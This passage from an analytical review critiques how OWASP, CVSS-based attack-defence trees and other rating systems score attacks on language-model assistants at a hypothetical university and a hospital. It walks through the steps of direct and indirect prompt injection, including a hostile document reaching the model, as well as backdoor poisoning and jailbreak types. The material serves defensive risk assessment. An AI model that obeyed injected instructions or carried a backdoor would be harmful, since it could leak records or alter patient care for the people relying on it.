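| | Non-compliance | 5 (clear violation) | 5 (the same) |
| | Privacy | 7 (thousands of people) | 7 (the same) |

Likelihood is the average of the first eight scores. For injection this is

(6 + 4 + 7 + 6 + 9 + 5 + 9 + 8) / 8 = 54 / 8 = 6.75

The technical impact is (5 + 0 + 0 + 7) / 4 = 3 and the business impact is (7 + 5 + 5 + 7) / 4 = 6. Pankajakshan and colleagues average these two to get an impact of 4.5.

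For poisoning, the likelihood is

(6 + 4 + 0 + 9 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 8) / 8 = 34 / 8 = 4.25

The technical impact is (0 + 7 + 0 + 9) / 4 = 4 and the business impact is (7 + 9 + 5 + 7) / 4 = 7. The overall impact is the average of the two, 5.5.

OWASP calls an average below 3 Low, from 3 to just under 6 Medium, and 6 or more High. The assessor then reads the severity of the risk from a second table:

| | Likelihood Low | Likelihood Medium | Likelihood High |
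|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact High** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Impact Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Impact Low** | Note | Low | Medium |

Injection has a High likelihood and a Medium impact, so its risk is High. Poisoning is Medium on both, so its risk is Medium. The method starts from the formula risk = likelihood × impact, but the ratings are not multiplied at this stage.

### How stable the ratings are

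The recalculations in the next table are not in Pankajakshan and colleagues' paper. They apply OWASP's cut-offs to altered versions of the published scores.

| Attack | Change | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | None | 6.75 | 4.5 | High |
| Injection | Staff review the logs (detection 8 → 3) | 6.125 | 4.5 | High |
| Injection | Log review, and exploitation becomes difficult (5 → 3) | 5.875 | 4.5 | Medium |
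| Injection | Business impact only | 6.75 | 6 | Critical |
| Injection | Minimal non-sensitive disclosure (confidentiality 5 → 2) | 6.75 | 4.125 | High |
| Poisoning | None | 4.25 | 5.5 | Medium |
| Poisoning | Business impact only | 4.25 | 7 | High |
| Poisoning | Extensive critical disclosure (confidentiality 0 → 7) | 4.25 | 6.375 | High |

Log review takes five points off the injection total, but the rating stays at High. Making exploitation harder takes off only two more, and the rating drops to Medium. If the university did these in the opposite order, the likelihood would first fall to 6.5, still High, and the rating would drop to Medium only after log review, so a manager who sees only the labels would credit whichever countermeasure came last.

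The choice of impact score matters even more. OWASP tells assessors to use business impact if they have good information about it, and technical impact otherwise. In its example, a technical impact of 7.25 and a business impact of 2.25 give a Low risk because only business impact is used. Averaging the two would make the risk Medium. Pankajakshan and colleagues do average them, as does *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a statistical test of rating systems. Following OWASP's instruction raises both university risks by one level, but injection's business impact is exactly 6, so one point less on any business factor would return it to High. Since the university is hypothetical, there is no real business information about it, and neither version is clearly correct.

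Averaging can also understate a serious harm when other harms are absent. An attack that disclosed all of a system's data would score 9 for confidentiality. If it did no other technical damage and investigators could fully trace the attacker, the technical impact would be (9 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, which is Low. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a risk assessment of assistants built on language models, avoids this by taking the highest of four impact scores (financial, operational, safety and privacy). Taking the highest impact score in the university case would make injection Critical and poisoning High, as using business impact alone does.

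### What an injection could disclose

Pankajakshan and colleagues justify their confidentiality score for injection with the phrase "Minimal non-sensitive data disclosed", which scores 2 on OWASP's scale, but in their score table they list "Extensive critical data disclosed" with a score of 5. OWASP scores that answer 7 and has no confidentiality option worth 5. Organisations may change the scores, and OWASP's own worked example uses a 2 for motive where the options are 1, 4 and 9, but Pankajakshan and colleagues don't mention changing the confidentiality scores.

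Correcting this one score does not affect the result, because the impact is 4.125 with a score of 2 and 4.75 with a score of 7, both of which are Medium. However, the business scores also assume a large leak that discloses data about thousands of students and leads to fines. If an injection disclosed only minor information, these scores would have to fall too. With a minor financial effect (3), minimal damage to reputation (1), a minor violation (2) and one person's privacy affected (3), technical and business impact would both be 2.25, the overall impact would be Low and the injection risk would fall to Medium.

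The small leak seems closer to the system as described. In the paper's diagram, the assistant fetches only information the user is authorised to see. If ordinary software enforces this before the model receives anything, a student's prompt can't retrieve level 2 data. Someone who guessed a lecturer's password could get that data by asking an ordinary question, and would hardly need an injection. An indirect injection like EchoLeak's would be more dangerous because it could use the lecturer's access, but the university assessment covers only attackers who type their own prompts.

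The poisoning scores have the opposite problem. The paper gives confidentiality a 0, although it says an attacker could use a backdoor in a poisoned model to extract information about students and faculty. Four of OWASP's five options for confidentiality would raise both the impact and the overall risk to High, while the fifth, "minimal non-sensitive data", would leave both at Medium. The paper also describes awareness of the vulnerability as "hidden", which OWASP scores as 4, but gives it 1, the score for "unknown". Correcting this raises the likelihood to 4.625, which is still Medium.

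The technical explanation of injection suggests that it discloses little, and the privacy explanation of poisoning suggests that it discloses a lot. If so, injection is Medium and poisoning High, which reverses the published order. This doesn't prove that the university should deal with poisoning first, but the published order depends on an unsettled question about access to level 2. An engineer could probably answer it in an afternoon by checking where the software enforces the access rules.

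### When a countermeasure changes the impact

When Pankajakshan and colleagues rescore a risk after a countermeasure, they let better security lower the vulnerability scores, and therefore the likelihood, but leave the attacker and impact scores unchanged. They reason that an attacker who gets past a stronger filter can do as much damage as before, and that assuming the worst case guards against oversights.

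This rule is right for filters, and it stops an assessor from improving a rating by assuming that a successful attacker will do less harm. But it also sets a minimum risk. The attacker scores for injection add up to 23, and each of the four vulnerability factors scores at least 1, so the likelihood can't fall below 27 / 8 = 3.375, which is Medium. With the impact fixed at Medium, no countermeasure could bring the injection risk down to Low.

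The rule fails for countermeasures that limit what a successful attacker can reach, such as moving the estate agency's bank details out of its mailbox. Suppose a student's injection could reach level 2, and the university then removes level 2 from the assistant. The model is as easy to fool as before, so the likelihood remains 6.75, but a successful injection now discloses little beyond the system prompt and course information. With the same scores as for the small leak above, the impact falls from 4.5 to 2.25 and the risk from High to Medium, whereas the rule would leave the risk at High. Reviewing logs and making exploitation harder would then bring the risk down to Low. Staff would lose a useful function, so the university might prefer to give them a separate assistant.

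Most current guidance treats impact as something a defender can change. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, that developers can at best reduce the likelihood or the impact of injection. When a model can call tools, the impact is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. He favours giving a model only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing. OWASP's (2026) announcement of the 2026 Top 10 quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, who wants developers to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to enforce limits on what it can access and do. Pankajakshan and colleagues also recommend limiting a model's permissions, under excessive agency in their general list of countermeasures, but their scoring rule does not account for the benefit.

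Log review poses a related problem because it can affect both likelihood and impact. OWASP counts detection as part of likelihood, and the prospect of discovery may well deter students who are logged in under their own names. But a review the next morning doesn't stop the first attack, and much of its value is in limiting the loss afterwards. An assessor could record this as a lower impact, as long as the same improvement doesn't count in full towards both scores.

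A better rule would keep the impact rating fixed unless the countermeasure changes what a successful attacker can do or how quickly the university can respond. The assessor would then have to name the data or action that is no longer available to the attacker, which a colleague can check.

### What a small team gets from the method

The university could use this method without a history of incidents or a statistician. Two or three people who know the system could go through the sixteen factors in a meeting. They would have to say who the attacker is, which components fail, and what the organisation would lose. Technical staff often leave out the losses, while managers often leave out the attacker and the components. Pankajakshan and colleagues also provide a template that lists the ten risks in the 2023 OWASP Top 10, with causes, consequences and countermeasures, and leaves the ratings for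 each organisation to fill in.

The written reasons are probably more useful than the ratings. Readers can find the contradictions about confidentiality only because Pankajakshan and colleagues published their reasons for each score. OWASP says that in many settings an assessor can record the answers and look for the factors that most affect the result, without calculating anything. It recommends the formal calculation where people need to defend or repeat a rating, and warns that the estimates are very uncertain. Its page now opens with a disclaimer about years of debate over the method, especially the weighting of attackers' skill, and refers readers to more established alternatives, including the NIST guide.

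OWASP's skill factor rates how skilled the group of attackers is, with a more skilled group scoring higher. For poisoning in the university case, Pankajakshan and colleagues instead describe the skills an attacker would need, such as in-depth knowledge of the model's training. Using the factor this way makes a more demanding attack look more likely, although fewer people could carry it out.

The averages would not be meaningful even if the answers were correct. The scores are ordinal, meaning they put answers in order without measuring the distance between them. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that addition and multiplication are undefined on such a scale. For injection, for example, the method counts a fall in detection from 8 to 3 the same as a fall in awareness from 9 to 4, but nobody has measured whether these changes prevent the same number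 of attacks. Krisper also objects to arbitrary thresholds and to the loss of information about uncertainty, since an assessor who can't decide between 3 and 9 has to enter a single number.

The thresholds can put risks in the wrong order even if one accepts the averages. A risk that scores 5.875 for both likelihood and impact is rated Medium, while one with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 6 is rated High, although multiplying likelihood by impact gives about 34.5 for the first and 18 for the second. Krisper gives an example from the American risk analyst Cox. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first would arguably be rated a Medium hazard and the second High.

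Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical tables of this kind can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They can do worse than chance when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The university's two risks fit that pattern, since injection is more likely and poisoning more damaging, but two risks are too few to establish a trend. In two online experiments with 2,699 participants, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, found that such tables were not always better than plain text for presenting results.

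Krisper would replace the scores with estimated ranges for real quantities, such as attacks per year and money lost, and simulate the result many times. The university could then compare the cost of a countermeasure with the losses it would prevent, which it can't do with ratings such as "High" or "6.75". OWASP gives the example of spending $100,000 to stop fraud that loses $2,000 a year, which would take 50 years to pay for itself. But the university would have to base its ranges on judgement or records, and these can disagree widely. For instance, practitioners put prompt injection first in the 2026 Top 10, although it would not make the list on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

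A small team can still use the sixteen factors without treating the scores as accurate to two decimal places. It can score each doubtful factor at its lowest and highest plausible values, and report both ratings if they differ. For the university, injection and poisoning would then both range from Medium to High, so neither would clearly come first. The rating for injection would depend on what a student can reach, and the rating for poisoning on what a backdoor could disclose. The team should check the access rules for level 2 before it spends money on a better filter.

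## A hospital assistant analysed with attack–defence trees

Pankajakshan and colleagues scored prompt injection as a single event, although an attacker has to complete several steps before an injection does any harm. A defender who wants to know which step to make harder needs a separate score for each. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (March 2026), Neha Nagaraja and Hayretdin Bahsi draw the attacks on a hospital's assistant as trees, score each step with part of the CVSS formula, and recalculate the scores after adding countermeasures. They analysed a modelled hospital system and did not attack a working one. The study's numbers come from published flaws in other software and from the two researchers' judgement.

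### The assistant and what attackers want from it

The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians. A web application passes each question to an orchestrator, software that plans the work, calls tools and stores intermediate results. The orchestrator can fetch electronic health records from the hospital's own platform and consult outside services, such as translators and clinical knowledge bases. It then assembles a prompt for the language model. The hospital may run the model itself or rent it, and may have fine-tuned it.

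Nagaraja and Bahsi had already gone through this design part by part with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat. Their list contained conventional attacks such as stealing a password, attacks on the model such as poisoning its training data, and conversational attacks such as prompt injection. In the new study they ask what an attacker could achieve by combining these, and they choose three goals:

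- **Altering care**, for instance by making the assistant recommend a drug that the patient must not take.
- **Leaking health records.**
- **Blocking access to records**, for instance by flooding the assistant with requests while clinicians are treating an emergency.

### How the trees work

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and branches downwards into the steps that would achieve it. Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. He can steal a notebook that contains it, or he can intercept transactions and break their weak encryption. An OR node joins these two options because either is enough, and the second option is itself an AND node because the thief must both intercept the transactions and break the encryption. An ordered AND node also requires the steps to succeed in sequence.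 *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) formally defined this node and named it SAND.

An attack–defence tree adds the defender's countermeasures to an attack tree as separate nodes. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) attributes the idea to Kordy and colleagues. In the hospital's trees, a countermeasure makes an attack step harder but never removes it.

Nagaraja and Bahsi divide every attack path into preconditions, execution and impact. Preconditions are what the attacker must already have achieved, such as control of a clinician's account, and execution is the attack itself, such as submitting the injection. An ordered AND joins the two, because an injection is useless until the attacker can get it to the model. They count impact only once, at the goal at the top of the tree. Otherwise, a path would look more damaging simply because it had more steps.

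The division also helps to sort countermeasures. A stronger login makes a precondition harder to meet, a prompt filter makes execution harder, and restricting which records the assistant can read limits the impact.

### Scoring one step

For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi calculate the exploitability part of a CVSS score. The formula comes from version 3.1 of the standard, which belongs to FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports computer-security incident teams:

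*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

| Factor | What it describes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (*AV*) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical contact 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (*AC*) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (*PR*) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
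| User interaction (*UI*) | Whether somebody other than the attacker has to act | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi assume an unchanged scope throughout and use the matching weights for privileges, because all three goals lie within the assistant's own security domain. The highest possible value is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, for an attack over a network that needs no special conditions, no account and no help from anyone else. The same attack with high complexity has a value of 2.22.

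To choose the four ratings for a step, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a published flaw that an attacker would exploit in a similar way, and copy its ratings. If several flaws fit, they take the one that is easiest to exploit. Some steps are so specific to language models that no flaw matches, and for these they adapt the ratings of a comparable flaw and record their reasons. This method lets them score the steps at the design stage, before the hospital has any software to test. It also means that the score for hijacking a clinician's computer is based on a flaw in another product.

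The impact has its own formula:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for High, 0.22 for Low and 0 for None. The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same formulas and the rounding rule. Scores are always rounded up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1.

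### Combining the steps

An expert who works with such trees normally assigns values only to the basic steps, and a fixed procedure calculates everything above them, as *Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012) explains. Nagaraja and Bahsi use these rules:

- At an OR node, the result is the highest *E* among the branches, because the attacker picks the easiest.
- At an AND node, it is the lowest *E*, because the hardest requirement determines the difficulty.
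- For a whole path, it is the lower of two values, the *E* of the preconditions and the *E* of the execution step.

Before applying the rule for a path, they adjust the complexity of the execution step. It becomes low if most of the preconditions have low complexity, and high otherwise, including when there is a tie. The idea is that an attacker with a stable foothold will find the next step easier than one who depends on rare timing. They pass on only the complexity because passing on privileges and user interaction as well would count the same obstacle twice.

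### The prompt-injection path

The most fully calculated attack path is prompt injection meant to alter patient care. The attacker must first gain control of the model's input, and the tree includes five ways to do this.

| Precondition | *E* before | Countermeasure (cost level) | *E* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a user's login | 2.84 | Multi-factor login (3) and short-lived session tokens (2) | 0.71 |
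| Hijack a user's computer | 3.89 | Tie sessions to approved devices (3) | 1.62 |
| Be a malicious authorised user | 2.84 | Restrict permissions by role (2) | 1.23 |
| Steal an API key, a credential that programs use | 2.07 | Narrow what each key permits (2) | 0.90 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks (2) | 1.62 |

Without countermeasures, the easiest way in is to hijack a computer, so the preconditions together have an *E* of 3.89. Interception has high complexity and the other four have low complexity, so the execution step keeps low complexity. The attacker can then inject instructions directly, or indirectly through a translator, knowledge base or tool. Both have an *E* of 3.89, and so does the path:

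min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89

Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the harm to integrity as High and the other two kinds of harm as None, which gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The sum is 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5, a High severity.

This result depends on the flaw chosen to represent a hijacked computer. If that flaw had required the user to click on something, its *E* would have been 2.84, the same as for the next-easiest ways in, and the path would have scored 6.5, a Medium severity.

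### What the countermeasures achieve

The cost levels run from 1, a minor configuration change that users don't notice, to 4, an organisation-wide programme that needs sustained work. They cover engineering, infrastructure, operations and disruption to users. Besides the countermeasures in the table above, the hospital can add guardrails to the execution step: normalising or paraphrasing incoming text (level 2), separating data from instructions with delimiters (level 1), and using rules and filters against attempts to override instructions (levels 2 to 3). These guardrails raise the complexity to High. The hospital can also require a person to approve high-impact actions (level 4), which counts as user interaction.

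| Treatment | *E* of preconditions | *E* of execution | *E* of path | Base score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 (High) | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 (Medium) | 3 |
| Harden all preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 (Medium) | 2–3 |
| Guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 (Medium) | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 (Medium) | 2–4 |

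Each base score is the sum of the impact and *E*, rounded up to one decimal place. For example, 3.60 + 1.62 = 5.22 gives 5.3, and 3.60 + 2.22 = 5.82 gives 5.9. Hardening the preconditions also lowers the *E* of execution even without a guardrail, because three of the five now have high complexity.

Human approval brings no further drop once the hospital has hardened every precondition. The preconditions already keep the path at 1.62, so making the execution step harder does not change the minimum. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a practical advantage because it can help a hospital avoid adding a second control for the same reduction. They would still consider human approval as a last resort for dangerous clinical actions.

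The cost column is less helpful. It lists protecting computers at level 3 and hardening all preconditions at levels 2 to 3, although the second includes the first plus five other countermeasures. The second entry is a range of levels, not a total, so readers can't use it to find the greatest reduction for the money, which was one of the study's research questions.

The exploitability ratings after treatment are also judgements. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat multi-factor login as raising the required privileges from Low to High, but FIRST reserves High for significant control of the component, such as an administrator's. A stolen clinician's login gives the thief a clinician's access, however hard it was to steal. Higher attack complexity would describe the obstacle better, though the path's score would stay the same in this case. Attack complexity has only two values, so once one guardrail has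 raised it, others can't raise it further. Delimiters at level 1 could therefore lower the score as much as the whole set of guardrails, although a model can still misread the text between them.

The treatments leave the impact fixed, as Pankajakshan and colleagues' scoring rule does, even though the trees can include countermeasures that limit damage. If the hospital kept the assistant away from treatment decisions, so that an injection could do only Low harm to integrity, the impact would fall to 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. The score would fall to 5.3 with the path as easy to attack as before, the same reduction as from hardening all five preconditions. CVSS handles such changes with environmental metrics, which let an organisation re-rate a flaw for its own setting. FIRST also puts site-specific countermeasures there, so the scores after treatment are, strictly speaking, environmental scores,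 although the arithmetic is the same here.

### A document from a stranger

In this tree, every injection begins with a compromised prompt channel. That is reasonable for direct injection, but an indirect attacker may only have to send something that the system reads, as EchoLeak showed. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) describe indirect injection this way themselves in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, a companion study of the same hospital. The precondition in their example is that the system uses outside sources without sanitising the text.

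The tree therefore needs a sixth precondition, in which the attacker sends a document that the assistant reads, such as a referral letter or an entry in a clinical knowledge base. The attack works over a network, has low complexity, and requires no privileges or user action, so *E* is 3.89. None of the countermeasures for the other five preconditions affects this one.

If the hospital hardens those five, the easiest precondition still has an *E* of 3.89. Three of the six have high complexity (the stolen login, the hijacked computer and the intercepted session) and three have low. The tie counts as high, so the execution step has an *E* of 2.22. By Nagaraja and Bahsi's own rules, the path's *E* is then min(3.89, 2.22) = 2.22, not 1.62.

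The next table extends the calculation to the other treatments. The column for six preconditions and the row for guardrails with human approval are recalculations that do not appear in the study.

| Treatment | Five preconditions: *E* and score | Six preconditions: *E* and score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89, 7.5 | 3.89, 7.5 |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84, 6.5 | 3.89, 7.5 |
| Harden the original five preconditions | 1.62, 5.3 | 2.22, 5.9 |
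| Guardrails only | 2.22, 5.9 | 2.22, 5.9 |
| Guardrails and human approval | 1.62, 5.3 | 1.62, 5.3 |
| Harden the original five and require human approval | 1.62, 5.3 | 1.62, 5.3 |

The extra precondition changes the advice. Hardening the five preconditions is no longer better than adding guardrails, which can be much simpler to install. Human approval, which had seemed to add nothing, now lowers the path's score from 2.22 to 1.62. Protecting users' computers alone achieves nothing, because the attacker can send a document instead.

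The network rating matches the one Microsoft and the US vulnerability database gave EchoLeak, but FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) recommends that analysts normally score flaws in document parsing as local, however the document arrives. A local rating would lower the *E* of the sixth precondition to 2.52, but the path with the five hardened preconditions would stay at 2.22, because execution is the harder stage.

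The figure of 2.22 is generous because it depends on counting a tie as high complexity, which lowers the score, although Nagaraja and Bahsi call that choice conservative. If ties counted as low, the execution step would stay at 3.89 and the path would score 7.5, as if the hospital had done nothing. Leaving out short-lived session tokens would have the same effect, even though they do nothing to stop a stranger's letter, because the stolen login would then have low complexity and make low the majority rating.

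Under the majority rule, a hospital can appear safer when it has more ways in. The original tree has four preconditions with low complexity and one with high complexity. Adding three more with high complexity would create a tie and lower the path's score from 7.5 to 5.9, although the attacker would still have all the original options. An attacker uses one way in at a time, so the execution step should take its complexity from the one used.

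### Why most paths score 7.5

The study reports scores for fifteen branches across the three goals before treatment, and thirteen of them are 7.5. The exceptions are interception of the web session, at 5.9, and flooding the assistant with prompts, at 6.5. These scores are of very little use to a hospital deciding which attack to deal with first.

Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering to two modelling choices. They concentrated on network attacks that typically need no privileges or user interaction, and they gave each goal one High harm and no others. The rule for OR nodes adds to the clustering because a single easy way in raises a whole group of preconditions to 3.89. The more thoroughly an analyst searches for ways in, the more likely the group is to reach that maximum.

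Altering care, leaking records and blocking access all have an impact score of 3.60, which is harder to defend in a hospital because a recommendation that could kill a patient counts the same as an outage. FIRST places threats to life outside the scope of CVSS and expects organisations to consider them separately. The companion study does this with a clinical scale that runs from no harm to life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system.

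In reply to the concern about clustering, Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that the levels matter less than the changes after treatment, and that the trees show where to spend effort. They have a good point about the trees, which show differences that a single score hides. Prompt injection and tampering with the orchestrator both score 7.5, but the hospital would deal with injection by protecting computers and prompts, and with tampering by checking task integrity and separating data from different sessions.

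The argument about changes is weaker because the changes come from the same few weights as the levels, so they cluster too. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat both of these paths in four ways, and the eight resulting paths have only three values of *E* between them (2.84, 2.22 and 1.62). For the orchestrator, guardrails alone, hardened preconditions alone and both together all result in 1.62. This is partly because CVSS gives the same weight, 0.62, to needing an ordinary account and to needing a user's action.

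Bahar and Wazan had criticised CVSS for rating different attacks on language models too similarly. Nagaraja and Bahsi hoped that whole paths would be easier to tell apart than single attacks, but the base scores don't show this. They suggest repeating the analysis with CVSS 4.0, which has more detailed metrics. This might separate some of the branches, but it wouldn't add a missing precondition.

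### Layered defences

The minimum rule does not account for layered defence, in which an attacker who gets past one obstacle meets another. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker has a 10% chance of meeting the preconditions and then a 20% chance of a successful injection. The whole attack has a 2% chance of success, which falls to 1% if human approval halves the chance of a successful injection. The minimum rule would give 10% in both cases, as if human approval had no effect.

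Budde and Stoelinga multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack. In their PIN code example, the two steps of the attack on the encryption have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, so the attack has a probability of 0.0095. Stealing the notebook, with a probability of 0.07, is the most likely attack. The right rule for combining values depends on what they represent. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018) lists the usual choices at an AND node: probabilities multiply, costs add up, and the minimum time is that of the slowest step.

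Taking the minimum at an AND node is reasonable when the number stands for difficulty, because an attacker skilled enough for the hardest step can presumably manage the others. Even for probabilities, the minimum is a cautious upper limit, since the chance of completing two steps can't exceed the chance of completing the less likely one. But taking the maximum at an OR node underestimates the attacker's chance of success. If an attacker could try five independent ways in, each with a 20% chance, at least one would work about 67% of the time, but the maximum rule would still give 20%. The method therefore doesn't account for the protection a second obstacle adds to a path, or for the risk added by a second way around it.

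FIRST's guidance on chains of flaws differs from the minimum rule, though neither lowers the score for extra layers. An example in FIRST's *User Guide* combines a remote flaw that does little damage with a local flaw that does a great deal. The analyst takes the exploitability of the remote flaw and the impact of the local one, because the remote flaw gives the attacker the local access needed. The chain has an *E* of 2.84 and a score of 8.8, whereas the minimum rule would give 1.83 and 7.8. FIRST offers this as guidance, not as a formal metric.

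The warning against paying twice is therefore unsafe for the hospital to rely on. It comes from the choice of rule, and no experiment supports it. Following it might lead the hospital to leave out human approval, which would be one of the few obstacles left if a malicious letter got past the filters.

### Exploitability and likelihood

Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to estimate the likelihood of a path. The two are related, since FIRST gives network attacks a higher weight partly because more people could carry them out. CVSS ratings also exist for a huge number of flaws, whereas a hospital still designing its assistant has no incidents of its own to count. Nagaraja and Bahsi think their estimates would be inherently vague without a source like CVSS.

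But a flaw can be easy to exploit without anyone exploiting it. EchoLeak had the highest possible exploitability and no known victims. In NIST's terms, exploitability mainly affects how likely an attack is to succeed once started, and much less how likely someone is to start one. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave out FIRST's separate metric for the likelihood of attack, which is based on available attack code and known attacks. FIRST also warns that CVSS measures severity and that organisations should not use it alone to assess risk.

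The weights are not frequencies either. According to FIRST, a group of specialists assigned real vulnerabilities to severity levels and worked with the accounting firm Deloitte to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched those levels. A reduction in *E* from 3.89 to 1.62 therefore doesn't mean that 58% fewer attacks will succeed.

In the companion study, Nagaraja and Bahsi rate likelihood separately, from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain). They consider how much an attacker must know about the hospital's procedures and how technically difficult the attack is. The top rating is for attacks that are trivial or have already been seen in practice, so real incidents can influence the result. The scale still relies on judgement and doesn't include the attacker's motive.

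A hospital could keep the tree and replace the CVSS values with its own estimates for each way in. For the malicious letter, it could count the documents from strangers that reach the assistant each year, assume a range for the share that might be hostile, and test how often an injection gets past both the guardrails and the person who approves the action. Multiplying these figures would give an expected number of successful attacks a year that accounts for each obstacle on the path. The share of hostile documents would be the hardest to estimate.

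## Fifty-six attacks scored with four rating systems

Nagaraja and Bahsi scored whole attack paths partly because an earlier study had found that CVSS gives single attacks similar scores. In that study, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (December 2024), Atmane Mansour Bahar and Ahmad Samer Wazan scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other rating systems. They concluded that existing systems are inadequate for ranking such attacks because the scores varied little from one attack to the next. Low variation is weak evidence for that conclusion. In their published scores, the worst attacks also differ from one rating system to another, which is arguably a bigger problem for a defender.

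### The attacks and the rating systems

Bahar and Wazan took the attacks from research papers, eight for each of seven types:

- white-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker can inspect the model's internal values;
- black-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker can only send prompts and read the answers;
- prompt injection;
- evasion, which makes small changes to a text so that a model misclassifies it;
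- model extraction, here mostly the recovery of memorised training data;
- model inference, which finds out whether a particular record was in the training data;
- poisoning, including hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training.

The four rating systems were CVSS version 3.1, DREAD, SSVC and a modified OWASP Risk Rating, which had scores up to 10 and left out the accountability factor.

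DREAD, which Microsoft developed, is named after its five factors: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The assessor scores each factor from 1 to 10 and averages the scores. An average below 4 is Low, and 7 or more is High. GCG is a white-box jailbreak that searches automatically for a string of characters to add to a prompt. Its DREAD score is (8 + 9 + 8 + 8 + 6) / 5 = 7.8, which is High.

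SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, produces a decision instead of a number. Bahar and Wazan used the version for suppliers, who decide how urgently to develop a fix. The assessor answers four questions and follows a decision tree to one of four results: Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle or Immediate.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does anyone exploit the flaw? | No; a proof of concept exists; yes |
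| How useful is it to an attacker? | Laborious, efficient or super efficient, depending on whether the attack can run automatically and how much each success yields |
| How much control does it give? | Partial or total |
| How much could it harm public safety? | Minimal or significant |

For GCG the answers are a proof of concept, super efficient, total and significant, and the result is Immediate.

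These results mean different things. A severity score describes how bad a flaw is in general, whereas a risk score must also reflect how likely an attack on a particular owner is and what that owner would lose. CVSS measures severity, as FIRST itself warns. A flaw has the same CVSS base score at two companies even though it can pose very different risks to them. The OWASP Risk Rating is designed to measure risk, so it includes the attackers' motive and the owner's business losses. DREAD covers ease of attack and general damage but not motive or business losses, so it is closer to severity.

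### Three language models as assessors

Bahar and Wazan estimate that scoring 56 attacks by hand with four systems could take experts months or even years. They used three language models instead, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI. They averaged the three scores for each factor, read the models' reasons and questioned those that seemed mistaken. For instance, Llama first rated black-box jailbreaks as requiring user interaction because the attacker has to type something. In CVSS, user interaction means action by someone other than the attacker, and Llama changed its rating after they explained this.

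To check the method, Bahar and Wazan had the models rate nine older software flaws that people had already rated. The models' CVSS ratings matched the human ratings on every factor for seven flaws. Their SSVC ratings matched completely for only one flaw, and on 27 of the 36 answers overall. Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. Such changes could explain the differences for two flaws that attackers may no longer exploit, but not for three others where the models rated the technical impact as partial instead of total.

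The agreement on CVSS is also less reassuring because the nine flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so the models' training data may have included their published scores. No published scores existed for new attacks on language models.

### Two measures of variation

For DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating, Bahar and Wazan used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0% when all the scores are identical. The eight white-box jailbreaks have reproducibility scores of 9, 6, 7, 6, 9, 8, 6 and 9. Their mean is 7.5 and their standard deviation is 1.32, so the coefficient is 17.6%.

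CVSS and SSVC use categories, so the study measures their variation by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of attacks in each category. If all eight attacks of a type work over a network, the entropy of the attack vector is 0. Five of the eight extraction attacks have high complexity and three have low complexity, which gives

*H* = −(⅝ log₂ ⅝ + ⅜ log₂ ⅜) = 0.95

The highest possible value for two categories is 1, when half the attacks fall into each.

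### Which factors separated the attacks

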